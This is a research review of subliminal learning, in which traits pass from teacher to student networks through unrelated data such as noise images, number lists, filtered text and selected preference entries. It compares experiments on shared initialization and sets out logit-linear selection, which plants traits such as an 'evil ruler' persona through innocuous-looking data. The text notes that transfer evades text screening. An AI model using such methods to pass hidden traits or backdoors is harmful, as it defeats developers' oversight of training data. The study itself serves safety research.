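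Within these limits, the one-step calculation predicts the student's final accuracy well. Before training any students, Madl calculated the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total change $d$. Across 54 kinds of noise, this cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's final accuracy. For noise that contained only fine detail, the calculation predicted an accuracy of 81.5%, and the actual accuracy was 82.5%. Madl had expected little transfer from this noise because digits are mostly smooth shapes. The approximation became less exact as the teacher moved further from its starting weights.

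Madl then tested teachers and students with different random starting weights. The overlap between the student's first update and the teacher's change, calculated before training, was zero or negative in every case. This correctly predicted that the students would end at chance.

### The kernel analysis

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* by calculating how a training step changes the student's answers, whereas the theorem deals with the student's weights. Let $g(x)$ be the hidden features that the network computes from an input $x$. The network has two heads, the matrices $W_z$ and $W_h$. The first produces the class scores $W_z g(x)$, and the second produces the auxiliary outputs $W_h g(x)$, which Li and colleagues call ghost outputs.

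If $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of sensitivities of the features to the weights of the hidden layers, the feature kernel is

$$K(x, x') = J_g(x)\, J_g(x')^\top.$$

The kernel measures how much a weight change that alters the features for $x'$ also alters those for $x$. If the kernel between a digit and a noise image is large, training on the noise will also change the network's features for the digit.

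Now suppose that the teacher takes one training step on a digit $x_o$, and that the student, from the same start, takes one step on a noise image $x_u$. With step sizes $\eta_T$ and $\eta$, the student's class scores for the digit change by

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \nabla_z \ell, \qquad M = W_z\, K(x_o, x_u)\, W_h^\top,$$

where $\nabla_z \ell$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its class scores. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The vector $-\nabla_z \ell$ is the change in the scores that would most improve the answer. Multiplying it by $M^\top$ gives the effect of the teacher's step on its auxiliary outputs for the noise image, and multiplying by $M$ gives the effect of the student's imitation on its own class scores. The inner product of $\Delta z$ with $-\nabla_z \ell$ is $\eta\,\eta_T |M^\top \nabla_z \ell|^2$, which cannot be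 negative. This is the square from the theorem again, since $Jd$ equals $-\eta_T M^\top \nabla_z \ell$.

The middle of $MM^\top$ contains the product $W_h^\top W_h$, whose rank is at most the number of auxiliary outputs, so with few outputs, much of what the teacher learned cannot reach the student. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose sharply between one and ten auxiliary outputs and then levelled off at no more than about 83%. A forum note by zroe1, who calls its ideas speculative, reports a related pattern in the last hidden layer of a digit network, where the number of directions that stood out from the untrained weights roughly equalled the number of auxiliary outputs.

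The kernel also gives a reason to train on noise. If $K(x_o, x_u)$ is close to zero, nothing passes from teacher to student. Li and colleagues argue that random noise affects many features at once and so overlaps with almost any task. As they predicted, students trained on noise did better than students trained on real digit images.

When the teacher trains for many steps, the formula splits into three terms. The first keeps the form $MM^\top$ at every step of the student's training. The second comes from gradual changes in the sensitivities as the weights move, and the third comes from the teacher's training on all the other images. Li and colleagues treat the second and third terms as noise that averages out, so that the first builds up over time. That would explain why Kitkana and Arora saw such weak agreement at each step and such a large effect at the end. This explanation is plausible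 but unproven, because the derivation assumes the averaging. Training on other images of a 7 presumably helps the student with a given 7, while training on images of a 1 may not, so these effects need not cancel.

Li and colleagues tested the analysis on a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs:

| Condition | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared initialization | 75.16% |
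| Shared initialization, both heads frozen | 73.11% |
| Shared initialization, hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
| Different initialization | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |

In the third condition, the hidden layer was frozen and the class head was untrained, so the student's answers to digits could not change and its accuracy had to match that of an untrained student. The second condition is more informative. The student learned nearly as well when only its hidden layer could change, so transfer does not depend on training the heads.

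Li and colleagues conclude from the 9.52% that a shared initialization is "a strict prerequisite", but their formula does not imply this. When the teacher and student start from different weights, the matrix for the way out is no longer the transpose of the one for the way back, and their product need not be positive. Transfer is then no longer guaranteed, but this does not prove that it must fail. The experiment is also limited because it did not vary the heads and the hidden layer separately. In the condition with different initialization, the teacher trained "from a different initial state", so the student apparently differed from its teacher in all three parts at once.

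### New hidden layers with the same heads

Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time and kept the teacher's initial weights in the rest. They repeated each comparison with 20 random seeds. Their standard network has two hidden layers of 256 units, a class head and an auxiliary head with ten outputs, and the student trains on 300,000 noise images.

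New starting weights in the first hidden layer, the second, or both weakened transfer, but transfer recovered when the auxiliary head had enough outputs. New weights in the auxiliary head strongly suppressed transfer. New weights in the class head left the student at chance, regardless of the number of auxiliary outputs.

In the most striking result, a student with new random weights in both hidden layers classified 96.82% of real digits correctly, compared with 96.86% for its teacher, a difference within the margin of error. The run was designed to give the student every advantage. The auxiliary head had 500 outputs, and the student trained on five million noise images. Brockers and colleagues also froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head so that the shared parts could not drift apart.

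Some algebra explains how this is possible. Let $z_T$ and $z_S$ be the teacher's and student's features for the same image, and let $\Omega_A$ be the auxiliary head that they share. Leaving aside constants, a student that matches the teacher's auxiliary outputs satisfies

$$\Omega_A z_S = \Omega_A z_T.$$

With 500 outputs and 256 features, a random $\Omega_A$ allows only one solution, $z_S = z_T$. The student must learn to compute the teacher's features from the pixels. With five million examples it can do this from a random start, much as any student in the two-weight model reaches $(1,2)$ once it has enough inputs. The shared class head then turns those features into the right digit. This is close to ordinary distillation of a network's hidden features. Each image gives the student far more information than three auxiliary outputs would, or than a short list of numbers gives a student language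 model.

With fewer outputs than features, the student can recover only part of $z_T$. Brockers and colleagues estimate that the signal for each class shrinks to about $m/d$ of its strength in the teacher, where $m$ is the number of auxiliary outputs and $d$ here is the number of features. For ten outputs and 256 features, that is about 4%. But when the two networks shared all their starting weights, a single auxiliary output was enough for an accuracy of about 83%, given enough noise images. Sharing the hidden layers thus greatly reduces how much information the student needs from the teacher, though sharing them is not strictly necessary.

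The hidden layers need not match, so the teacher and student can have different architectures. Transfer persisted in students that shared only the heads with the teacher, including students with one hidden layer more or fewer and a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. The student needed a capacity similar to the teacher's, because students with a very narrow first layer could not reproduce the teacher's features, and those with a very wide one fitted the noise images without learning a rule that also worked for digits.

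### Why the heads matter

The class head needs to match because nothing in the student's training can correct it. Brockers and colleagues prove that a student with a new random class head scores 10% on average, even if its hidden features are identical to the teacher's. The ten rows of a random head are equally likely to come in any order, so for a given image each of the ten digits is equally likely to get the highest score. A single student may still do better by luck, and Brockers and colleagues note that accuracies above 20% are not unusual. A student that scores near chance may still have learned from the teacher, because its hidden layers may separate the digits while its class head attaches the wrong labels.

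A mismatch in the auxiliary head does a different kind of damage. The student then learns features that give the right auxiliary outputs through the wrong head, and these are a distorted version of the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues calculate the effect of adding random noise of size $\delta$ to the student's auxiliary head. At the start of training, the cosine between the student's and the teacher's weight changes is on average at most

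$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

times its value without the noise, where $r$ is proportional to $\delta$. In their standard network the weights of the head lie between −0.0625 and 0.0625, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.036 makes $r$ equal to 1. The cosine then falls by at least 29%. In the experiments, the first hidden layer followed this curve closely and the second fell away faster.

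Unlike the class head, the auxiliary head takes part in the student's training and can partly recover if the hidden layers start from the teacher's initial weights. The student's features are then similar enough to the teacher's for training to realign the auxiliary head. If both the auxiliary head and the hidden layers are new, the student lacks these similar features, and Brockers and colleagues' theory predicts no transfer.

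Heads that match at the start can also drift apart. Brockers and colleagues gave the teacher and student the same starting weights, then raised the number of features towards 10,000. The teacher remained accurate, but the student's accuracy collapsed. Random drift in the student's auxiliary head caused most of this loss, and freezing that head made the decline much slower.

Drift may also explain Chauhan and Shah's result with fast-learning teachers. They attribute the failure to the loss of a common coordinate system, but don't show which layer is responsible. Training changed the teacher's class head but not its auxiliary head, and the student kept the original class head. The similarity of hidden features, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and size, fell only from 0.96 to 0.89, while the student's accuracy dropped to chance. A class head that no longer fitted the features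 would explain such a large drop in accuracy. Repeating the test with the teacher's class head frozen would show how much of the failure is due to the change in that head.

### Heads and hidden layers varied separately

Most of the conflict between Li and colleagues and Brockers and colleagues disappears once the results are arranged by what the student shared with its teacher at the start:

| Hidden layers | Auxiliary head | Class head | Result |
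|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | 75.16% (Li and colleagues); 55.28% (Kitkana and Arora) |
| different | different | different | 9.52% (Li and colleagues); chance (Madl) |
| different | same | same | up to 96.82% (Brockers and colleagues) |
| same | different | same | strongly reduced (Brockers and colleagues); about 16% (Chauhan and Shah) |
| same | same | different | chance (Brockers and colleagues) |
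| same | different | different | chance (Chauhan and Shah) |

The networks differ in size and training, so the percentages are not comparable from row to row. The second row is based on the assumption that a different initialization meant new weights throughout the network, which is the natural reading of both papers. If so, Brockers and colleagues would expect the failed transfer that Li and colleagues found, because a different class head alone lowers the average to 10%, whatever the hidden layers have learned.

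Chauhan and Shah's results fit the same pattern, though one of them is weaker than they suggest. Replacing only the auxiliary part of the output layer lowered their student's accuracy by 26.3 points, from a baseline of 42.3% to about 16%. They describe this as well above chance, but they treat 15.2%, the accuracy of a student with a frozen input layer, as roughly chance.

Some disagreement remains over the theory. Li and colleagues claim that a shared initialization is strictly necessary, but this is too strong if it includes the hidden layers. Brockers and colleagues state in their summary of the theory that good performance requires both similar initial weights and a shared auxiliary head, yet their best student had new hidden layers and matched its teacher. Their summary probably holds for small auxiliary heads but not for very large ones.

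A direct check would be to run Li and colleagues' network with the teacher's initial heads and a new hidden layer. The network has 20 auxiliary outputs for 100 features, so by Brockers and colleagues' estimate about a fifth of the signal would survive, and the student should score above chance (10%). If it stayed at chance, the two accounts would contradict each other.

In Brockers and colleagues' tests, the student still shares some of its teacher's starting weights, because its output heads come from the same random draw. The heads make up about 2% of all the weights in the standard network and about a third in the run that reached 96.82%, which had 500 auxiliary outputs. Two heads drawn independently at random would almost never be compatible, so for small networks trained from scratch, the requirement of a shared initialization still applies to the output heads, though not to the other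 weights.

The output heads of pretrained language models, by contrast, are no longer random. Training on similar text could make two models' heads compatible even if their starting weights were unrelated. Traits might then pass between models that don't share starting weights. Madl has found cases of this, as have Tang and colleagues.

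## Language models that differ in one property at a time

Some researchers still expect hidden transmission between pretrained language models to require a shared initialization. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a preference into a particular shift in the numbers it writes. In this account, a student can recover the preference from the shift only if it has the same structure, and the paper concludes that "shared initialization is required".

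Tang and colleagues tested trait transmission between pairs of pretrained models that differ in initialization, data order, corpus, size or architecture. If a trait transfers between even one pair of models that don't share a property, then transfer can happen without sharing it. Measuring how much a shared property helps requires pairs that are otherwise alike, and the Pythia models come close to that.

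Most of the comparisons use variants of Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights. The teachers learned to complete 50 sentences about a favourite animal with "dog", "cat", "lion" or "pig". Each student trained on 10,000 of its teacher's number lists, and control students trained on lists from the teacher's base model before fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues measured the probability of the animal's name after 50 new sentences of the same kind. Before training, the 160M models gave these animals probabilities between about 0.1% and 1.2%.

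The second family comes from *DataDecide* (2025), a suite of models that vary in corpus, size, initialization and data order. Tang and colleagues used the suite's one-billion-parameter OLMo models, and the main trait they studied was a preference for elephants.

### Students that beat every control

Transfer between different models depends heavily on the training settings, and many settings produce none. Tang and colleagues therefore tried many combinations, usually with ten versions of each teacher and 30 to 56 settings for the student. Averaging over all the combinations can hide the effect. In one test, Pythia-160M taught a model with a different initialization and data order. Even with the six dog teachers that worked best on this student, the probability of "dog" rose by a mean of only 0.5 percentage points and a median of 0.09.

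They instead counted exceedances. An exceedance is a student that gives the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models does. Suppose a pair has ten teachers and 30 student settings, which makes 300 students and 30 controls. If the teachers' preference had no effect, each student would have about a 1 in 31 chance of beating all 30 controls, so about ten of the 300 would do so by luck.

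To find how many exceedances could arise by chance, Tang and colleagues shuffled the labels 20,000 times. Each time, they picked one run at random from each student setting, labeled it the control, and counted the exceedances again. If the real count is higher than every shuffled count, the p-value is 0.00005, the lowest possible with 20,000 shuffles.

The test can detect transfer that occurs under only a minority of settings, but it doesn't measure how much transfer a developer should expect from ordinary settings.

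### Initialization, data order and corpus

The table covers about 72,000 students trained on number lists. The gains are in percentage points over the matched control and include only the exceedances.

| Teacher and student | Exceedances | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M variants** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
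| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B variants** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
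| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row has the lowest possible p-value. Chance alone would rarely have produced exceedances in more than 2% to 6% of students. The preference passed in both directions even between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, so it can pass between models that differ in architecture, size, corpus and initialization.

How much each property helps is a separate matter, and the medians are a poor guide to it. They suggest that sharing the data order more than doubles the gain when the initialization differs, from 0.8 to 1.9 points. The results for each animal show otherwise:

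| Animal | Same initialization, different order | Different initialization, same order | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 54%, median 10.4 | 28%, median 3.3 | 14%, median 5.6 |
| Cat | 54%, median 2.1 | 16%, median 1.1 | 19%, median 0.9 |
| Lion | 24%, median 1.5 | 5%, median 1.1 | 19%, median 0.5 |
| Pig | 40%, median 0.4 | 13%, median 0.2 | 22%, median 0.4 |

For dogs, the gain is larger when both properties differ. Dogs also have the largest gains of any animal, and they make up 52% of the exceedances in the middle column but only 19% in the last. This difference in the share of dogs explains much of the gap between the pooled medians. Dog students in the last column also had to beat the best of 56 controls for each pair, compared with 30 in the middle column. A higher threshold reduces the number of students that exceed it and raises the median gain among those that do.

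Comparing all the students, with the same settings on both sides, avoids these problems. For dogs, students that shared only the initialization with their teacher gained 7 to 8 points more on average than students with a different one. Students with the teacher's base weights gained another 38 points. Sharing the data order made no detectable difference to the average when the initialization differed. In Pythia, a shared initialization helps, but most of the same-model advantage comes from what the two models have in common after pretraining.

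In the OLMo experiments, by contrast, students that shared only the corpus with their teacher did at least as well as students that shared only the initialization, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tang and colleagues also gave the same teachers' lists to two kinds of student, both pretrained on a different corpus from the teacher, but only one with the teacher's initialization. The students with the teacher's initialization gained 0.3 points less on average, which is within the noise.

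One possible reason is that the Pythia models saw the same documents in a different order, while the OLMo models saw different documents. Training on different documents might make two models so different that a shared initialization no longer helps. But the experiments also differ in model size and in the animal used, so this is only a guess.

### How far to trust the gains

The smallest gains are open to doubt because the number lists differ in length. The teachers had learned to give one-word answers and stop, so they also wrote short lists. The typical dog teacher made from Pythia-160M wrote about two numbers per list, while the untuned model wrote nearly 13, which the filter cut to ten. The controls therefore trained on much longer lists than the students did.

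Training on ordinary lists can also make a model less likely to name animals. In one set of controls, the median probability of "dog" fell from 0.82% to 0.43%. If short lists lower this probability less, a student can appear to gain when it has only lost less than its control. This could explain apparent gains only up to the animal's original probability, which is at most about 1.2 percentage points in the 160M models. It could explain the typical results for pigs, but not the median dog gains of 3.3 and 5.6 points.

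In OLMo, the original probability of "elephant" was between 2.3% and 3.5%. The median gains between different models are about that large, but the largest are 12 to 14 points.

Tang and colleagues measured ten animals to check whether short lists raise the probability of animal names in general. In the two cross-model cases where transfer was large enough to measure, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 and 3.3 points, and no other animal's rose by more than 0.1. A control teacher fine-tuned to complete the same sentences with neutral words would have been a more direct test.

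Another limit is that the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after as many as 20 passes through the lists, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. In one set of same-model runs of that length, the loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats. A rise of 1 nat means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, a little over a third of the probability it gave before. The control students also got worse but didn't acquire the preference, so the damage alone doesn't produce the trait. Transfer was already detectable in Pythia after much shorter training, and the OLMo students hardly deteriorated. The size of the Pythia gains may still be a poor estimate of what normal distillation would produce.

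The traits were also easy to transmit. Tang and colleagues chose animals that the models already ranked highly. They later added a few trees and colours, which also passed between different models. These experiments don't show whether a backdoor or a tendency to cheat could pass through numbers between models with different base weights.

### Released models with the wrong initial weights

Tang and colleagues had to train their own models to compare different initializations with the same data order. The three released "weight-seed" models do not allow this comparison, although EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, a page that explains the names of the Pythia variants, describes them as having the data order of Pythia-160M and a different initialization. The saved checkpoints show that this description is wrong.

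At step 0, the random weights of each weight-seed model differ from those of Pythia-160M. The distance between the two weight vectors is about $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of either, as expected for independent random vectors of equal length. At step 1, however, the weights are exactly those of Pythia-160M. Training can't have caused the change, because the learning rate in the first step is zero, so something else apparently reset the weights.

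The next check was whether the finished models descended from the reset weights. The matrix that turns tokens into vectors has spare rows for tokens that never occur in the data. Training shrinks these rows slightly but leaves their initial direction unchanged. In all three finished models, the spare rows pointed in the same direction as at step 1, with cosine similarities above 0.999999997.

The weight-seed models are nevertheless not copies of Pythia-160M. The optimizer keeps a running average of past gradients, and the reset seems to have left one gradient from the discarded weights in that average. Tang and colleagues calculated the update this gradient would cause in one part of the network, and it matched the actual update almost perfectly. By the end of training, the three models were as far from Pythia-160M as models trained on the data in another order.

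Each released weight-seed model has the same initialization as Pythia-160M. A researcher who used these models to study initialization could easily have mistaken any transfer between one of them and Pythia-160M for transfer between models with different initializations.

Tang and colleagues trained two new models with different initial weights and the original data order, and the table's row for that combination depends on them. The row in which both differ uses another set of released models, seed1 to seed3, whose initial weights turned out to be different, as described. The conclusion that transfer doesn't require a shared initialization would therefore stand without the two new models.

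### Soft labels between different models

The same-model advantage disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Each teacher had trained on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how well loved an animal is. It then scored the student's own continuations of 20,000 openings from the Pile. A word filter removed continuations that named an animal from the training data.

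Tang and colleagues paired ten Pythia-160M variants as teachers and students, in every combination for bears and lions and in fewer combinations for four other animals. After training, every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did. Students with the teacher's base weights did no better overall than students with a different initialization, data order or both.

Further tests of the bear preference used larger models and other families, including Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, an OLMo model made by AMD, and two generations of Qwen. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from a teacher built from a different model than from one built from its own base weights. This difference was about 30 points when AMD's model was the teacher and Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B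 was the student.

Full soft labels include the teacher's probability for "bear", so some of the transfer could be ordinary distillation of that probability. The evidence that shared weights don't matter may therefore be weaker than it looks.

In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues removed much of this direct route. They excluded 43 spellings of animal names, then computed the loss on only the teacher's ten most likely remaining tokens at each position. Transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control when teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, and almost disappeared when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M.

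With the direct route mostly closed, the same-model pair again had the advantage. Even its remaining transfer might have come through words related to bears, which stayed in the loss. This test covered only one pair of different models, which differ in size as well as initialization. A pair of 160M models with different initializations would be a better comparison. For now, the soft-label results are weak evidence that unrelated data can carry a trait between different models. The number lists are better evidence because they close the direct route completely.

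The practical risk does not depend on this distinction. A judge model read samples of the filtered text and found references to the target animal in 0.29% of the students' continuations and 0.09% of the controls'. The preference still transferred with so few references, so a developer who screens only the text would miss the transfer.

### Good teachers and good students

Transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. One retrained model was a rerun of Pythia-160M with newer training software, which uses a different learning-rate schedule. It strongly affected Pythia-160M when it was the teacher of dog preferences, but it learned little as Pythia-160M's student. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on the C4 corpus was a comparatively strong teacher, and the one trained on the Dolma corpus was a comparatively strong student.

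The distance between two sets of weights is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot explain these differences. How well a model passes on or takes up a preference also varies between experiments. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed the bear preference to every larger Pythia model about as well as to itself, but took up little from any of them. With number lists, the average gain for dogs didn't differ significantly between transmission from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M and the reverse.

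The strength of a teacher's preference only partly explains how much of it the student acquires. In one soft-label experiment, Tang and colleagues moved the sentences about bears from the end of each synthetic document to the beginning. The teachers preferred bears about as strongly as before, but their students acquired much less of the preference. Writing the sentences in the first person produced the strongest preference in teachers but the least transfer to students.

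Shared base weights usually outweigh such differences when the data are number lists. Tang and colleagues trained students with and without the teacher's base weights on the same lists and compared them throughout training. The students with the teacher's base weights were ahead at every stage in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and in all 15 OLMo comparisons. In both exceptions, the teacher was the rerun with newer software. Students with its base weights peaked early and fell to 11% of that peak, on average, by the end of training. Students made from Pythia-160M and from another rerun overtook them between the tenth and twentieth pass through the data.

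A smaller study used five Pythia-410M models with different random seeds, each as both teacher and student. It arranged the results in a confusion matrix, with one row per teacher and one column per student. If shared base weights mattered most, the highest values would lie on the diagonal, where teacher and student come from the same model.

Each teacher had a steering vector that pushed it towards entertainment topics. The training data were 10,000 questions, each with two ready-made answers. The students trained to favour the answer whose probability rose more when the teacher's steering vector was switched on. Students did not clearly learn the trait best from teachers with the same seed. Only the models from seeds 3 and 4 seemed able to teach and learn the trait well, and the data from the seed 3 teacher worked best on all the students.

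However, seeds 3 and 4 are unusual. Van der Wal and colleagues had examined 50 Pythia training runs and found only two outliers, which were these seeds at the 410M size. The loss in both runs jumped suddenly during pretraining, and the finished models scored unusually low on standard tests. The pattern in the grid may therefore have more to do with two unstable runs than with initialization.

The weight-seed fault almost certainly did not affect the grid. The list of models that van der Wal and colleagues released includes weight-seed variants only at the 160M size, and the 410M study used the numbered seeds. Tang and colleagues confirmed that the initial weights differ for three of the numbered seeds at 160M, but they did not report the same check at 410M. The numbered seeds change the initial weights and the data batches together, so the grid could not have isolated the effect of initialization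 even with five ordinary models.

### Transfer between stages of one training run

Checkpoints can be used to study teaching and learning separately. Those from the same run share an initialization and data order but differ in how much training they have had. Tang and colleagues made teachers and students from each of 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, from step 75,000 to the end of pretraining at step 143,000, and tested all 169 combinations with number lists.

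Little transfer occurred when both checkpoints came from early in pretraining. The early teachers named the dog almost every time, so a lack of preference does not explain this result. Transfer rose sharply later in pretraining, at a point that varied by model.

In some of these weak results, the teacher and student started from the same checkpoint and so had identical base weights. The one-step theorem allows for such weak results because it sets no minimum size for the effect.

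A simple formula describes the grid well. If $M_{ts}$ is the transfer from a teacher at checkpoint $t$ to a student at checkpoint $s$, then

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s + c\, e^{-|t-s|/L}.$$

The factor $a_t$ measures how well checkpoint $t$ teaches, and $b_s$ measures how readily checkpoint $s$ learns. The last term adds a bonus for checkpoints that are close together in training. The size of the bonus is set by $c$, and $L$ sets how quickly it fades with distance.

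Across 13 such grids, for different Pythia variants and animals, the product $a_t b_s$ alone explained 85% to 97% of the variation. Adding the bonus for closeness raised this to 95% to 98%. The full formula also worked well in three of four OLMo runs. Among checkpoints of one run, the separate abilities to teach and to learn therefore matter much more than closeness. But these checkpoints have a lot in common, and closeness could matter more between models with separate training histories.

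A model's ability to teach a trait and its ability to learn one need not develop together. Pythia-160M's step-85,000 checkpoint was a better teacher than student. Its number lists affected later checkpoints more strongly than they affected a copy of itself.

With soft labels the difference was clearer and appeared much earlier. Tang and colleagues built 33 grids for the bear preference, most of them between models with different initializations, data orders or corpora. In every grid, a teacher from step 2,000 could pass the preference to students from late in pretraining. Late teachers had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to a student from step 2,000. Students became able to learn the preference between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The soft-label teachers had learned from documents instead of short sentences, so the type of label may not be the only reason for the earlier start.

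Transfer between two models can fail because the teacher cannot pass on the trait, because the student cannot learn it, or because the two are incompatible. To attribute a failure to incompatibility, an experimenter has to show that the same teacher can influence another student and that the same student can learn from another teacher.

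## Transfer between model families

Comparing models from different developers can show whether a trait passes between a teacher and student that have little in common, but it cannot isolate the effect of initialization. The result depends a good deal on the training data. Traits have passed only weakly between families through number lists. In some studies they have passed more clearly through ordinary text, but a filter can miss clues to the trait in such text.

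### Numbers from Qwen to Llama

Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer through numbers between OpenAI's models and Qwen, but Tang and colleagues found some between Pythia and OLMo. Feng and colleagues tested two assistant models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted a Qwen teacher to love cats and had it write one million number lists, a hundred times the usual amount. They then trained one student from each model on a single pass through the lists.

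The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent. Before training, Llama had not named the cat once in 1,000 answers, so its true rate was probably below about 0.3%, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. Each setting had only one seed, but runs with two seeds per student on 200,000 of the lists showed the same gap between Qwen and Llama.

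However, this comparison uses the untrained Llama as its baseline. A control student trained on lists from an unprompted Qwen would show how much of the rise comes from the teacher's cat preference.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B changes very little in the standard experiment even when its teacher is another Llama, so part of its weak response to Qwen may be a general resistance to this kind of training. To separate that resistance from the effect of switching model families, Feng and colleagues would need to train a Llama student on a million lists from a cat-loving Llama.

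*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) also reports some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models. Tang and colleagues describe these results as a few modest cases that still need a systematic study. Across Schrodi and colleagues' experiments, small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed hidden transmission. The weak transfer between Gemma and Qwen may therefore have causes other than the models' different weights.

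### Letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron

Traits do not always transfer between families through ordinary text either. Dubiński and colleagues repeated their letter-counting experiment with a student from another developer, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. They trained it on answers to general instructions, again written by a fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B teacher.

The Nemotron student got 9.5% of the counts right. A control student, trained on the original Qwen model's answers, got 9.3%, and the untrained Nemotron got 9.8%. With 3,300 test questions, the sampling error on the difference between the two students is about ±1.4 percentage points, so a gain of more than two points over the control is unlikely. By comparison, a Qwen student gained 17.5 points over its control in the weaker of the two Qwen experiments.

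Dubiński and colleagues checked that Nemotron could learn the task by training it on labelled counting questions. After two passes through them, it got 80.9% right, so the failure was not due to a general inability to count letters.

Nemotron started much lower than Qwen3.6, but that is not enough to explain why the transfer failed. Nemotron began barely above 9.1%, the score a model would get by always giving the same number, because the test has equal numbers of questions for each correct answer from 0 to 10. Qwen3.6 began at 27.3%. A low start could matter if the teacher's answers can only strengthen a skill the student already has. But when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which began at about 10%, the student still improved more than its control.

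The experiment lacks a Nemotron teacher. Learning to count from labelled questions is much easier than learning to count from answers about other subjects. If a Nemotron student could learn to count from a Nemotron teacher's answers about other subjects, its failure with a Qwen teacher would be good evidence that the two families are incompatible for this trait.

### Hidden effects in preference data

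In the standard experiment, a teacher model writes the training data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, got a similar effect by selecting from existing texts. Their method, logit-linear selection, uses a preference dataset, in which each entry has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Developers normally use such data to make assistants more helpful.

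The method needs a system prompt $s$ that describes the trait, such as a love of owls. A scoring model then calculates the probability of both answers with the system prompt and without it. If $p$ is the user's prompt, $r^+$ the preferred answer and $r^-$ the rejected one, the score is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p, s)}{P(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p)}{P(r^- \mid p)}.$$

The score is positive if the system prompt strengthens the scoring model's preference for the better answer. Here is an example with invented log-probabilities:

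| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | −40 | −42 | 2 |
| Owl prompt | −43 | −46 | 3 |

The score is 3 − 2 = 1. The owl prompt makes both answers less likely, as it might if neither is related to owls. It lowers the rejected answer's probability more, so the entry would count in favour of owls.

Abhishek Shetty, who worked on the study, describes the experiments in the MIT lecture slides *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (2026). The scoring model was OLMo2-7B, and the data were Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset. The researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth of the entries and removed any directly related to the trait. For an animal preference, they removed every entry that mentioned the animal. For a foreign language, they used only English entries.

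The student trains on what is left, without the system prompt, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The researchers then gave the student ten general-knowledge prompts and collected 100 answers to each. In one example from the slides, a student answered a question about personal budgeting by warning of "the elephant in the bushes", and used the phrase for large unexpected bills.

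Students also began answering in a language absent from their training data and speaking as an evil ruler. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the selected entries affected models with varying architectures. The student therefore does not have to be a copy of the model that selected its data.

### The log-linear account

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain these results with a simple approximation. They suppose that a model's log-probability for an answer is close to an inner product of two vectors:

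$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r).$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ depends only on the system prompt, and $\psi(p, r)$ depends only on the user's prompt and the answer. Each has about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts. The approximation is therefore a strong claim about how regular a language model's behaviour is.

Let $\phi(\varnothing)$ be the vector for no system prompt, and let $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$. Adding the owl prompt changes the log-probability of an answer by about $v \cdot \psi(p, r)$. Even for answers about budgeting, which have little to do with owls, this product will rarely be exactly zero. It will be slightly positive for some answers and slightly negative for others.

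For a preference entry, the relevant vector is the difference between its two answers, and the score is approximately

$$\Delta \approx v \cdot \big(\psi(p, r^+) - \psi(p, r^-)\big).$$

Entries with high scores have vectors that point slightly in the direction of $v$. When the selected vectors are added together, their components along $v$ accumulate, while their other components point in many directions and partly cancel. No single entry needs to seem to be about owls. According to Aden-Ali and colleagues, preference data suit the method better than ordinary question-and-answer data because their vectors cover more varied directions.

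Deriving a change in the student from this sum requires assumptions about training, which Syla and Li (2026) set out in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on Shetty's lecture. They assume that fine-tuning leaves $\psi$ nearly unchanged and mostly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default behaviour. If $\phi(\varnothing)$ moves towards $v$, the student will act as though it had the owl prompt.

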